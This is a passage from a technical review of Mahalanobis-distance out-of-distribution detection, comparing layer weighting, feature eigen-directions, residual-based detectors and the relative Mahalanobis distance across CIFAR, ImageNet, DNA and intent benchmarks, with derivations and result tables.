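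Adversarial tuning also gave unstable results when Kamoi and Kobayashi tried it. With SVHN as the out-of-distribution dataset, they got an AUROC of 67.5% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where Lee and colleagues had reported 95.5%. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet they got 93.2%, higher than the reported 84.4%.

Lee and colleagues also reported that the Mahalanobis score detected adversarial images, and that it did so better than earlier detectors in most tests. Later work, including *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, found that such scores are vulnerable to small changes in the input.

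### Outliers that the tuning had not seen

A user might have some OOD images, but not of the kind that will appear later. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this case by tuning the full detector on one OOD dataset and measuring its AUROC on another.

| Network | OOD test data | Tuned on the same dataset | Tuned on SVHN | Tuned on the other photograph set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% |
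| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | LSUN | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 99.5% | 87.8% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | LSUN | 99.7% | 86.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet | 97.4% | 71.9% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | LSUN | 97.9% | 68.8% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 98.2% | 58.4% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | LSUN | 98.2% | 43.4% | 98.4% |

In the last column, the detector was tuned on LSUN when tested on Tiny ImageNet, and on Tiny ImageNet when tested on LSUN. Settings transferred between these two datasets with almost no loss. On the CIFAR-100 networks, settings tuned on SVHN transferred badly to both, and the detector on the ResNet did worse than chance on LSUN. The loss was moderate in the opposite direction. The CIFAR-100 DenseNet had an AUROC of 91.6% on SVHN after tuning on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 97.1% after tuning on SVHN itself.

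An AUROC of 43.4% means that the detector tended to rate the scene photographs as slightly more in-distribution than the CIFAR-100 test images. Negative layer weights could cause this, and the logistic regression doesn't rule them out. Suppose a typical ID image scores 10 at each of two layers, an image from the tuning outliers scores 20 and 8, and an image from another OOD dataset scores 9 and 20. Weights of 1 and −0.5 separate the tuning data well, giving the ID image a total of 5 and the outlier 16. But the other OOD image gets −1, so the detector rates it as more in-distribution than the ID image. Equal weights would have given totals of 20, 28 and 29, separating both OOD images from the ID image.

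ODIN was also sensitive to the choice of OOD images for tuning, although Liang and colleagues had written that this choice appeared to be unimportant. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, tuning on SVHN instead of LSUN lowered ODIN's AUROC on LSUN from 85.6% to 51.7%. This was still better than the Mahalanobis detector's 43.4%.

The good transfer between Tiny ImageNet and LSUN is only limited evidence that tuning on one kind of outlier works for others. Both datasets consist of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so a detector tuned on one has already been tuned on images much like those in the other.

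### Detectors without outlier tuning

Shafaei and colleagues (2019) were among the first to object to this way of testing. They compared 15 detectors and discussed the risk that settings tuned on one OOD dataset would fail on others. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) called that comparison's protocol less biased, and they modified both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector so that neither needed OOD images for tuning.

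For the Mahalanobis detector, they weighted every layer equally. They chose the step size using only ID images, trying six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 and keeping the one at which the detector scored held-out ID images as most familiar on average. They argued that ID scores respond more strongly to the pixel step, as Liang and colleagues had observed for the softmax. Kamoi and Kobayashi's measurements on the CIFAR-10 ResNet contradict that argument for the Mahalanobis score, but also suggest another reason the rule can work. In the quadratic example, the ID score is lowest at t = 2. By then the OOD score has passed its minimum, and the gap between the two scores has grown from 4 to 6.

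The modified detector kept most of its performance on CIFAR-10 but lost more on CIFAR-100. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its TNR was 43.3% on SVHN, compared with the 82.5% that Lee and colleagues had reported with OOD tuning. On LSUN it was 82.6%, compared with 91.4%. ODIN's performance also fell sharply on SVHN, and the modified Mahalanobis detector had a higher TNR than ODIN in 15 of 16 comparisons.

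The exception was a version of LSUN made of small patches cut from the scenes. Hsu and colleagues tested this version and another with whole scenes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the detector rejected 82.6% of the shrunken scenes but only 31.6% of the patches. Both versions came from the same photographs, so the detector must have reacted strongly to how the researchers had prepared the images. Lee and colleagues had tested only shrunken images.

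Hsu and colleagues also ran a harder test with DomainNet, a dataset of larger images in several styles. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs from half of its 345 classes. When the OOD data were photographs from the other half, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.6% and a TNR of 5.1%, about the same as guessing, while softmax confidence had an AUROC of 75.1%. The Mahalanobis detector also did worse than softmax confidence on sketches and quick drawings, although it detected random noise almost perfectly. Both the data and the tuning differed from the 2018 tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from equal layer weights.

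Equal weights also give wider layers more influence on the sum. Under the Gaussian model, the squared distance of an ID image has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32 in a layer with 512 features, compared with a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of about 11 in a layer with 64. Ordinary variation in the wide layer can therefore hide a clear anomaly in the narrow one.

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) used only the penultimate layer because fitting weights to combine several layers requires OOD samples. They compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, all with a ResNet-34. Without any OOD tuning, the single-layer Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence on 14 pairs and a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12. When they tuned both Mahalanobis and ODIN on OOD samples, the counts were 14 and 11.

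In the 2018 ablation, the plain score was far behind ODIN on SVHN, but ODIN had been tuned on SVHN images and the plain score had not. In the results above, where neither method had access to OOD data, the single-layer score usually beat ODIN. Tajwar and colleagues still concluded that no detector was consistently best, since every method they tested lost to every other on at least two pairs.

Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, likewise avoided fitted weights, using either the penultimate layer alone or an equally weighted sum over layers. They applied the detector to gradual changes, such as the age of people in face photographs, the year of book reviews and the brightness of X-ray images. Representative outliers are hard to specify in advance for such changes.

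The simpler form has since become common. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* describes the penultimate layer as a frequent choice of features. In the Python library pytorch-ood, the standard Mahalanobis detector takes the output of a single feature encoder and leaves the input unchanged (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*). A separate class perturbs the input, with a default step size of 0.002.

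This single-layer form needs no outliers, gradients or extra passes through the network. However, it can miss anomalies that another layer would reveal, and the user has to choose the layer without knowing which anomalies will occur.

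## Removing feature directions: what the distance detects on CIFAR-10

Kamoi and Kobayashi removed eigen-directions from the features of a CIFAR-10 network and found that Mahalanobis detection worked just as well without the few high-variance directions that classification depended on. They were testing whether the score measures how confidently a network classifies an input, as Lee and colleagues' derivation of it from the softmax suggests.

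### Partial and marginal distances

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term per eigen-direction, so it is easy to leave terms out. For a chosen set S of directions, the partial distance is

D²_S(z) = the sum of p_i²/λ_i over all i in S,

where p_i is the projection of z − μ onto direction i and λ_i is the variance along it. Kamoi and Kobayashi sorted the 512 directions of their ResNet's penultimate layer by variance, largest first, and compared directions 1 to 9 with directions 10 to 512. To get a class-based score, they computed the distance to the nearest class mean within the chosen directions.

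They also defined a marginal distance, which replaces the class Gaussians with a single Gaussian:

D²_marg(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ_all⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all training features and Σ_all is their covariance around μ rather than around the class means. The marginal distance needs no labels, so *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) suggests it for text without class labels. It should be a poor measure of class membership, since an input midway between two classes can have a distance of zero.

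Σ_all includes variation between classes as well as within them, so its eigenvectors differ from those of the shared covariance. "Directions 1 to 9" therefore refers to a different set of nine directions in each version.

### Classification and detection without the top directions

For the classification test, Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a logistic regression to the CIFAR-10 features, using the directions of the marginal version. Its accuracy was 94.1% with all 512 directions, 94.1% with only the first 9, and 20.5% with the other 503, compared with 10% for guessing.

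They called the cut at nine arbitrary, but nine directions might be enough because ten class means span at most nine dimensions around their overall mean. If the classes lie far apart compared with the scatter inside them, the nine directions with the most variance will span roughly that space.

The detection test used SVHN as OOD data, with only the penultimate layer and no pixel step.

| Score | Directions used | AUROC |
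|---|---|---|
| Class-based Mahalanobis | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Class-based Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Class-based Mahalanobis | 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | all 512 | 93.92% |
| Marginal Mahalanobis | 10 to 512 | 93.94% |
| Euclidean distance to the mean | all 512 | 89.33% |

Dropping the top nine directions did not hurt detection, and the gain of 0.13 points is too small to mean much on a single network. Keeping only those nine lowered the score by almost six points, to slightly below that of the Euclidean distance. The marginal score on directions 10 to 512 is the row that matches the classification test. A logistic regression on these features can hardly tell the ten classes apart, yet they separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN as well as the full set does.

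### Why this is not classification confidence

The Mahalanobis score did not fail when the feature directions that hold class information were removed, and it did not work well on those directions alone. Ignoring the labels also made no difference. This suggests that the score does not measure classification confidence, which should depend on class information and is hard to define without classes.

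The top directions carry information that helps detect SVHN, since their AUROC of 88.09% is far above chance, but the full score performs equally well without that information.

The agreement between the class-based and marginal scores is also less surprising given that the two distances share most of their terms. If the features are rescaled so that the shared covariance becomes the identity matrix, the ten class means span at most nine dimensions around the overall mean. In the remaining 503 dimensions, every class mean equals the overall mean, and the gaps between classes add nothing to the covariance. At least 503 of the 512 terms are therefore identical in the two distances. The experiment shows that the other nine hardly mattered for detecting SVHN.

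The agreement held across more cases when Kamoi and Kobayashi used the full detector, with several layers, the pixel step and tuning on the OOD dataset under test. Across all 18 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data, the marginal version's AUROC was never more than 0.8 points below the class-based version's. Labels mattered more for some adversarial images. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the class-based version detected DeepFool attacks with an AUROC of 85.3%, compared with 73.5% for the marginal version.

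### How small variances reveal unfamiliar inputs

Kamoi and Kobayashi then compared how much SVHN and CIFAR-10 features vary along each eigen-direction. SVHN features varied more, even along directions in which CIFAR-10 features barely vary. Li and Li had reported a similar pattern for adversarial images in 2017.

Dividing by a small eigenvalue magnifies such deviations. In the earlier two-feature example, a point one unit from the mean along the narrow direction scored 25.

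Real deviations can be much smaller than this and still be detected, because there are hundreds of narrow directions and their terms add up. Suppose the features are Gaussian and independent, and the variance of OOD inputs is only 20% higher than that of ID inputs along each of 503 directions. One direction alone would give an AUROC of about 53%. The sum over all 503 would average 503 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 32, and 604 for OOD inputs, with a standard deviation of 38, which gives an AUROC of about 98%. These small differences don't add up in the same way in the Euclidean distance, because a few wide directions dominate its sum.

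### Adding ODIN's score

Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the Mahalanobis score with ODIN by adding ODIN's score as one more input to the logistic regression that weights the layers. They expected this to help because ODIN measures confidence from the softmax output, while the Mahalanobis score seems to rely on something else.

When tuning and testing used the same OOD dataset, the combination improved AUROC by at most 1.7 points over the marginal detector, which was already above 97% in every case. The gain was larger when tuning used SVHN and testing used other OOD data.

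| Network | OOD test data | ODIN | Marginal | Marginal with ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet | 90.3% | 92.9% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | LSUN | 94.1% | 93.0% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 82.9% | 89.4% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | LSUN | 81.1% | 88.1% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet | 68.2% | 74.1% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | LSUN | 66.3% | 71.6% | 84.5% |
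| CIFAR-100 ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 57.0% | 85.1% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet | LSUN | 51.7% | 76.7% | 56.4% |

In the first six rows, the combination beat both of its parts by at least five points, which is good evidence that they detect different things. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the combination did much worse than the marginal detector alone, because ODIN was close to chance there and a regression fitted to SVHN could not account for that.

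Tuning the combination on adversarial images could make it perform worse than chance. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as OOD data, adding ODIN lowered the AUROC from 88.4% to 34.7%. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that adversarial attacks manipulate the softmax output directly, so a regression trained on them gives ODIN's score the wrong weight.

### Other networks, other cuts

The removal experiment used one network and one far-OOD dataset. The closest independent confirmation comes from factory inspection. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) fitted a single Gaussian to features from an ImageNet-trained EfficientNet-B4, using images of flawless products. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect defects in 15 kinds of objects and textures.

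At the best layer, the AUROC was 96.7% with all 272 directions. Removing the lowest-variance directions, which together held only 1% of the variance, lowered it to 93.4%, and the same removal lowered the AUROC at all nine layers tested. Keeping only those directions gave 96.1%. Keeping only the lowest-variance directions that together held 0.01% of the variance, about 16 on average, still gave 89.6%. Rippel and colleagues suggest that these directions correspond to combinations of features that don't occur in normal images. A network trained only on normal images would have trouble learning them, whereas a network trained on ImageNet already has them.

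Where to cut is less clear. Kamoi and Kobayashi's top nine directions hold about 70% of the variance and the other 503 hold about 30%, so the average variance per direction is some 130 times larger in the top group. But the lower group still includes directions with moderate variance as well as some with very little, and the test doesn't show which of them matter.

On the same kind of defect data, Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière (2023), in *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*, tried to find the best cut automatically. Their rules included cutting at the largest ratio between neighboring eigenvalues and using artificial defects to see where the scores rise most. None of the rules matched the best cut across all categories. Variance may be an imperfect guide for choosing directions. *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection* (2023) reports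 that 30 to 40 directions picked for their detection performance beat any set picked by high or low variance, but picking them this way requires examples of the anomalies.

The type of training also matters. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested small networks that learn to classify by distance to a few examples, with one set of handwritten characters as ID data and another as OOD data. For one such type, prototypical networks, the marginal Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 80.3% and the Euclidean distance 84.7%. For matching networks, another type, the AUROCs were 57.5% and 72.4%. With an ordinary classifier of the same architecture, the Mahalanobis distance did much better than the Euclidean distance, at 80.7% against 47.5%.

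The result on labels may not extend to datasets with many classes. With 10 classes, the class-based and marginal distances can differ in only nine of the 512 feature dimensions. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they can differ in 999 of the 1,024 feature dimensions of SwinV2-B, so there is no reason to expect the two scores to agree.

The low-variance explanation does not always hold either. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found the opposite pattern on a near-OOD pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that the useful directions vary across pretrained models.

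Giving little weight to high-variance directions also makes the distance less sensitive to anomalies that lie mainly along them. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify skin lesions and tested detectors on photographs with ink marks. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink, which one would expect to be easier to detect because it resembles them less. In the network's features, the directions most sensitive to ink color tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a large change in color may add little to the score. Removing the five most color-sensitive directions narrowed the gap.

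### Detectors built on the leftover directions

If the narrow directions do most of the work, a detector can use them directly. The simplest such score, the residual, is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the high-variance directions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined it with the logits in four steps:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits need no added constants, and find the D directions along which the training features are largest. D was 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the others.
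2. Compute the residual of a new input, which is the length of what remains after removing those D directions.
3. Multiply it by a constant α, chosen so that the result equals the largest logit on average over the training data.
4. Treat the product as the logit of an extra class, "none of these", and use that class's softmax probability as the OOD score.

Suppose the largest logit averages 12 on training data and the residual averages 4, so α is 3. An input with logits of 12, 3 and 2 and a residual of 4 gets an extra logit of 12 and a score of about 50%. Increasing the residual to 6 raises the extra logit to 18 and the score to 99.8%. If the residual stays at 4 but the largest logit falls to 8, the score is 98%. A large residual and weak logits both raise the score, much as in the combination of the marginal distance with ODIN.

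Wang and colleagues tested this on BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet, with four OOD datasets. The average AUROC was 84.1% for the residual alone, 86.6% for the class-based Mahalanobis score and 90.9% for ViM. The residual's AUROC was 97.7% on close-up photographs of textures but only 76.8% on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, where the average residual was smallest. On a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, ViM's lead over the Mahalanobis score shrank to 0.2 points.

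The residual weights all leftover directions equally instead of dividing by their variance. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, restored this division for medical images. They trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the features of ID images, then computed the Mahalanobis distance of the reconstruction error instead of its length. In a test on cell images, the ratio of OOD to ID error was on average 1.64 times larger along the low-variance directions of the error than along the high-variance ones. Averaged over five tests, the AUROC rose from 81.6% to 86.0%, slightly above the 85.3% of Mahalanobis++. Another 2026 paper, *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measures the residual outside a learned subspace.

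Other detectors select directions by their effect on the logits. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) used the null space of the last layer's weight matrix, the directions in which features can change without changing any logit. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also used directions that have only a small effect on the logits. They argue that training barely changes features along these directions, so OOD inputs are not pulled toward the known classes there.

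In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, feature directions with low variance also tended to have little effect on the output, but this need not hold in other networks. Zöngür and colleagues studied the direction in an ImageNet ResNet-50 that adds the same amount to every logit and so leaves the softmax unchanged. It aligned most closely with the direction of highest variance, which a residual score discards. They scored each input by how similar its leftover features were to those of training images. When they chose the leftover directions by low variance, the AUROC on far-OOD data was 71.6%. Adding the direction that leaves the softmax unchanged raised it to 90.6%, and choosing all the leftover directions by their effect on the logits gave 92.7%.

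Discarding the directions that determine the class raised the AUROC on far-OOD data above the 87.8% that the same score reached with the complete feature vector. On near-OOD data, it lowered the AUROC from 71.8% to 67.5%.

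## Subtracting a background Gaussian for near-OOD inputs

The low-variance directions that separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs can be useless for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes. For these inputs, Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. It subtracts the distance to a single background Gaussian from the distance to each class, which cancels the contribution of every direction in which the class means coincide.

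### The relative distance

Let D_c²(z) be the squared distance from feature vector z to the mean of class c under the shared covariance Σ, and let D²_marg(z) be the marginal distance, which uses a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ_all. The relative distance to class c and the resulting score are

R_c(z) = D_c²(z) − D²_marg(z),

R(z) = the minimum over c of R_c(z).

The marginal distance is the same for every class, so subtracting it doesn't change which class is nearest. The score is therefore the ordinary Mahalanobis score minus the marginal distance. Unlike the 2018 detector, the method fits a background Gaussian to all training features without their labels, and subtracts each new input's marginal distance before applying the threshold. It has no settings to tune and needs no OOD examples.

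The earlier example had the values 1 and 3 in one class and 11 and 13 in the other, with a shared variance of 1. The single Gaussian has mean 7 and variance 26. An input at 12, the second class mean, has a relative distance of 0 − 25/26, or about −0.96. An input at 7, midway between the classes, has a relative distance of 25 − 0 = 25. Negative scores are normal. If the class distance is measured to each input's own class, both squared distances average exactly the number of features over the training set, so their difference averages zero.

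### A likelihood ratio up to constants

Ren and colleagues took the idea from their earlier work on deep generative models, which assign a density to each input. The raw density can fail to identify OOD inputs, so they had proposed dividing it by the density under a second model of the background.

With Gaussians, this ratio leads directly to the relative distance. Let p_c be the density of class c and p_0 the density of the background Gaussian. Taking logarithms gives

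log p_c(z) − log p_0(z) = −½ D_c²(z) + ½ D²_marg(z) + ½ (log det Σ_all − log det Σ),

and rearranging gives

R_c(z) = −2 log (p_c(z)/p_0(z)) + log det Σ_all − log det Σ.

The two determinants don't depend on the input or the class, so ranking inputs by the relative distance is the same as ranking them by the largest likelihood ratio over the classes.

The ratio also works with densities that aren't Gaussian. Ren and colleagues fitted normalizing flows, which are neural density models, to the features of a CIFAR-100 network and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The AUROC was 76.10% for the class densities alone and 78.34% for the ratio. With Gaussian densities, the ratio reached about 81%.

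### The diagnosis on CIFAR-100

The Gaussian results come from a Wide ResNet, a ResNet variant with more features per layer, trained on CIFAR-100. To see why the plain score did poorly at detecting CIFAR-10 images, Ren and colleagues split it into its terms p_i²/λ_i, one for each eigen-direction of the shared covariance. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the terms were clearly larger on average for CIFAR-10 images than for CIFAR-100 images, but in the remaining directions the averages were about the same.

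The remaining directions still affect the total. Their terms vary from image to image, and with enough of them this variation hides the difference in the top 120 directions. Subtracting a background Gaussian's term in each direction reduced the remaining directions' contributions to nearly zero but preserved the gap in the top directions, and the AUROC rose from 74.98% to 81.08%.

The partial distance of Kamoi and Kobayashi, which leaves out some directions, gave a slightly lower result. As Ren and colleagues added directions in order of decreasing variance, the AUROC rose to 79.72% at 76 directions and then fell. They found this peak by trying every possible number of directions, which required OOD images. Removing the highest-variance directions instead lowered the AUROC, although it had made no difference for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

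Ren and colleagues conjectured that the top directions distinguish classes and that the rest describe properties common to ID and OOD images. But they ranked the directions by variance within classes, which doesn't determine how far apart the class means lie. It is an empirical finding that, on this network, the directions with more variance within classes also tend to separate the class means more.

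### A simulation with one informative feature

They tested the conjecture on artificial data with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 within a class. Two ID classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, and two OOD groups had means of −3 and 3. All other features had mean zero in every group. They fitted the Gaussians to 10,000 points per class and tested on 100 points from each of the four groups.

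The first feature alone separates ID from OOD almost perfectly, because the OOD means lie eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. Yet the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 83.13%. An ID point's score averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. An OOD point's score averages 8² = 64 higher, at 1,088, with a standard deviation of 48. Treating both scores as normally distributed gives an AUROC of 83.4%, close to the measured value.

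The relative distance had an AUROC of 100%. Measured in within-class standard deviations, the ID means lie at ±4 and the OOD means at ±12, and the variance of all training points along the first feature is 1 + 16 = 17. The other 1,023 features cancel in the subtraction. A point at an ID mean scores 0 − 16/17, or about −0.9, and one at an OOD mean scores 64 − 144/17, or about 55.5. Ren and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained small one-layer networks on the two classes and used the networks' features instead of the raw data.

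The data fit the conjecture by design, so the simulation shows that uninformative directions can cause this failure, but not whether they do in real networks.

### Why most directions cancel exactly

The cancellation follows from how the two covariance matrices are related. The deviation of a training feature vector from the overall mean has two parts:

z_i − μ = (z_i − μ_c) + (μ_c − μ).

The first part is the scatter within the class and the second is the offset of the class mean. Within each class the first parts sum to zero, so the cross products between the two parts average out, leaving

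Σ_all = Σ + B,

B = (1/N) × the sum of N_c (μ_c − μ)(μ_c − μ)ᵀ over all classes c.

B is the between-class scatter. In the four-value example, the total variance of 26 is the within-class variance of 1 plus a between-class variance of 25.

We can always make Σ and B both diagonal by rescaling the features so that Σ becomes the identity matrix, then rotating them to the eigenvectors of the rescaled B. The rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, use an equivalent transformation and note that it doesn't change the relative distance.

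In these coordinates, let y_i be the position of the input along direction i, measured from the overall mean. Let m_ci be the position of class mean c and b_i the between-class variance. The within-class variance is 1 in every direction, so the total variance is 1 + b_i and

R_c(z) = the sum over i of [(y_i − m_ci)² − y_i²/(1 + b_i)].

If all class means coincide in coordinate i, m_ci and b_i are both zero, so the bracket becomes y_i² − y_i² = 0 for every input, however unusual.

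With K classes, at most K − 1 directions remain after this cancellation, because the K offsets μ_c − μ sum to zero when weighted by class size and so span at most K − 1 dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 network with 512 features, at least 503 terms are the same in the class-based and marginal distances and cancel, which leaves at most nine. This result is algebraic, so it holds whether or not the features are Gaussian, provided that both matrices are estimated from the same training data. It also reduces the computation needed for the score, since nine projections of 512 multiplications each replace the two full matrix products.

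The surviving directions don't all count equally. Expanding the bracket gives

y_i² × b_i/(1 + b_i) − 2 m_ci y_i + m_ci².

If the class means are far apart compared with the scatter, for example at b_i = 10, the squared term keeps 91% of its weight, and the bracket is close to the plain term (y_i − m_ci)². At b_i = 0.1, the squared term keeps only 9%. The subtraction therefore completely removes the contribution of directions in which the classes don't differ and shrinks the contribution of those in which they differ only slightly.

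### Why near-OOD and far-OOD tests disagree

Let T(z) be the sum of y_i² over all directions in which the class means coincide. The plain score and the marginal distance each equal T(z) plus a different contribution from the class-separating directions, so T(z) cancels in the relative distance.

SVHN images raise T(z) for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so Kamoi and Kobayashi could detect them equally well with either distance. For CIFAR-10 images and a CIFAR-100 classifier, most of T(z) seems to be noise, like the directions after the top 120, so the marginal distance provides little information for detecting these images. Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 52.88% for the marginal distance on this pair, which is close to chance, and 83.81% when they swapped the datasets.

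A calculation with 600 Gaussian features and 100 well-separated classes shows how large the effects can be. Up to 99 directions survive the subtraction and 501 cancel. Let the near-OOD inputs have 30% more variance than ID inputs in the 99 directions and the same variance elsewhere. Let the far-OOD inputs have 20% more variance in the 501 directions and the same variance in the 99. Treating the sums as normally distributed, and ignoring the search for the nearest class, gives these AUROCs:

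| OOD inputs | All 600 directions | Only the 99 class directions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 72% | 90% |
| Far-OOD | 97% | 50% |

The subtraction removes noise in the first row but removes the entire signal in the second. Real far-OOD inputs usually differ from ID inputs in the class directions too, so the loss may be less severe. But moving an input any distance along a cancelling direction still leaves its relative distance unchanged.

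The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. They describe different OOD inputs, and which directions are useful depends on where those inputs deviate.

A detector can also keep both groups of directions and weight them separately. In *WDiscOOD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) rescale the features by the within-class covariance and split them into a class-separating part and a residual part. They add the distance to the nearest class mean in the first part to α times the distance to the overall mean in the second. Setting α to zero would give something close to the relative distance. They set α to 5 for an ImageNet ResNet-50 and to 1 for a vision transformer. They found that the residual part alone identified OOD inputs better than other subspace methods and some scores computed from the classifier's output.

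### The background as a class not yet seen

Linderman and colleagues give the background Gaussian a more specific meaning using a Dirichlet process mixture model, a clustering model that always leaves some probability for a class that hasn't appeared in the data. The model draws a new class's mean from a broad Gaussian with covariance S, and the class's feature vectors vary around that mean with the shared covariance Σ. A feature vector from a new class therefore has covariance S + Σ when the class mean is unknown.

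In their CIFAR experiments, they set S to the covariance of the known class means. CIFAR classes are the same size, so S equals B, and S + Σ is the total covariance Σ_all. The background Gaussian is then exactly the model's prediction for a member of an unseen class. On this reading, the relative distance compares how well an input is explained by a known class and by a new class of the same general kind. The mixture model still differs mainly in that it adds up the evidence from all known classes, whereas the relative distance uses only the best-matching one. The AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 0.01 points on the CIFAR benchmarks.

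Subtracting a background Gaussian suits near-OOD detection well because a near-OOD input resembles the training data. A CIFAR-10 image shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier, for example, is roughly a photograph from one more class. A far-OOD input may fit neither the class Gaussians nor the background Gaussian, and if it is equally improbable under both, the likelihood ratio does not flag it.

The mixture model can also give each class its own covariance, estimated partly from the other classes. On CIFAR-10, this raised the near-OOD AUROC to 90.63%, from 89.83% with the relative distance. On ImageNet, full class covariances lowered it from 80.03% to 70.66%. Linderman and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the number of parameters grows with the number of classes.

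### Results before and after fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues tested four near-OOD tasks. Two pair CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, with each dataset serving once as ID data and once as OOD data. The third uses 250-letter DNA sequences, with ten bacteria classes as ID data and 60 others as OOD data. The fourth, CLINC, uses user requests sorted by intent, with requests that match none of the known intents as OOD data.

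For networks trained from scratch, the relative distance had the highest AUROC on all three tasks they tried.

| ID data | OOD data | Plain | Relative | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Known bacteria | Other bacteria | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |

With the background Gaussian subtracted, the score did much better than the plain score on two tasks, but it beat softmax confidence by at most 2.5 points, and by less than one point on the CIFAR pairs.

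They then measured the distances in the features of pretrained models, before and after fine-tuning on the labeled ID data. The models were ViT (a vision transformer), BiT (the ResNet variant from the previous section), and BERT (a language model). For the bacteria task, they pretrained BERT on DNA sequences.

| Model and task | Plain, pretrained | Relative, pretrained | Plain, fine-tuned | Relative, fine-tuned |
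|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | 94.42% | 93.09% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 89.73% | 99.87% | 98.82% |
| BiT, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 81.37% | 84.60% | 81.37% | 84.60% |
| BiT, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 86.70% | 89.87% | 94.57% | 94.94% |
| BERT, bacteria | 48.46% | 60.36% | 55.87% | 72.04% |
| BERT, CLINC intents | 75.48% | 91.98% | 97.92% | 97.62% |

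Without fine-tuning, the subtraction helped in every row, and most on CLINC. It also helped with CLIP features, raising the AUROC from 71.40% to 81.83% on CIFAR-100 and from 83.57% to 91.19% on CIFAR-10. A model that wasn't trained on the ID labels has presumably learned many features that don't separate these classes, so there is a lot of noise to remove.

After fine-tuning, the plain score was slightly better on both ViT tasks and on CLINC. The third row has the same numbers before and after fine-tuning, which looks like a copying error, so it is weak evidence either way.

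Ren and colleagues conjectured that fine-tuning makes most features useful for distinguishing ID from OOD inputs. Fine-tuning can change how OOD inputs behave in most directions, but it can't make the class means differ in most of them. A ViT of this size has 768 features, and the ten CIFAR-10 class means differ in at most nine directions, so at least 759 directions cancel, whatever the training. The plain score led by about one point, which suggests that, after fine-tuning, CIFAR-100 images also differed from ID images in directions that don't separate the ID classes. CIFAR-100 images are near-OOD in meaning, but in the fine-tuned features they behaved more like SVHN images had in the CIFAR-10 ResNet's features.

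### A score that declined during training

On the bacteria task, the plain score got worse as the classifier got better. Ren and colleagues tracked a convolutional network trained from scratch.

| Training step | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Plain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
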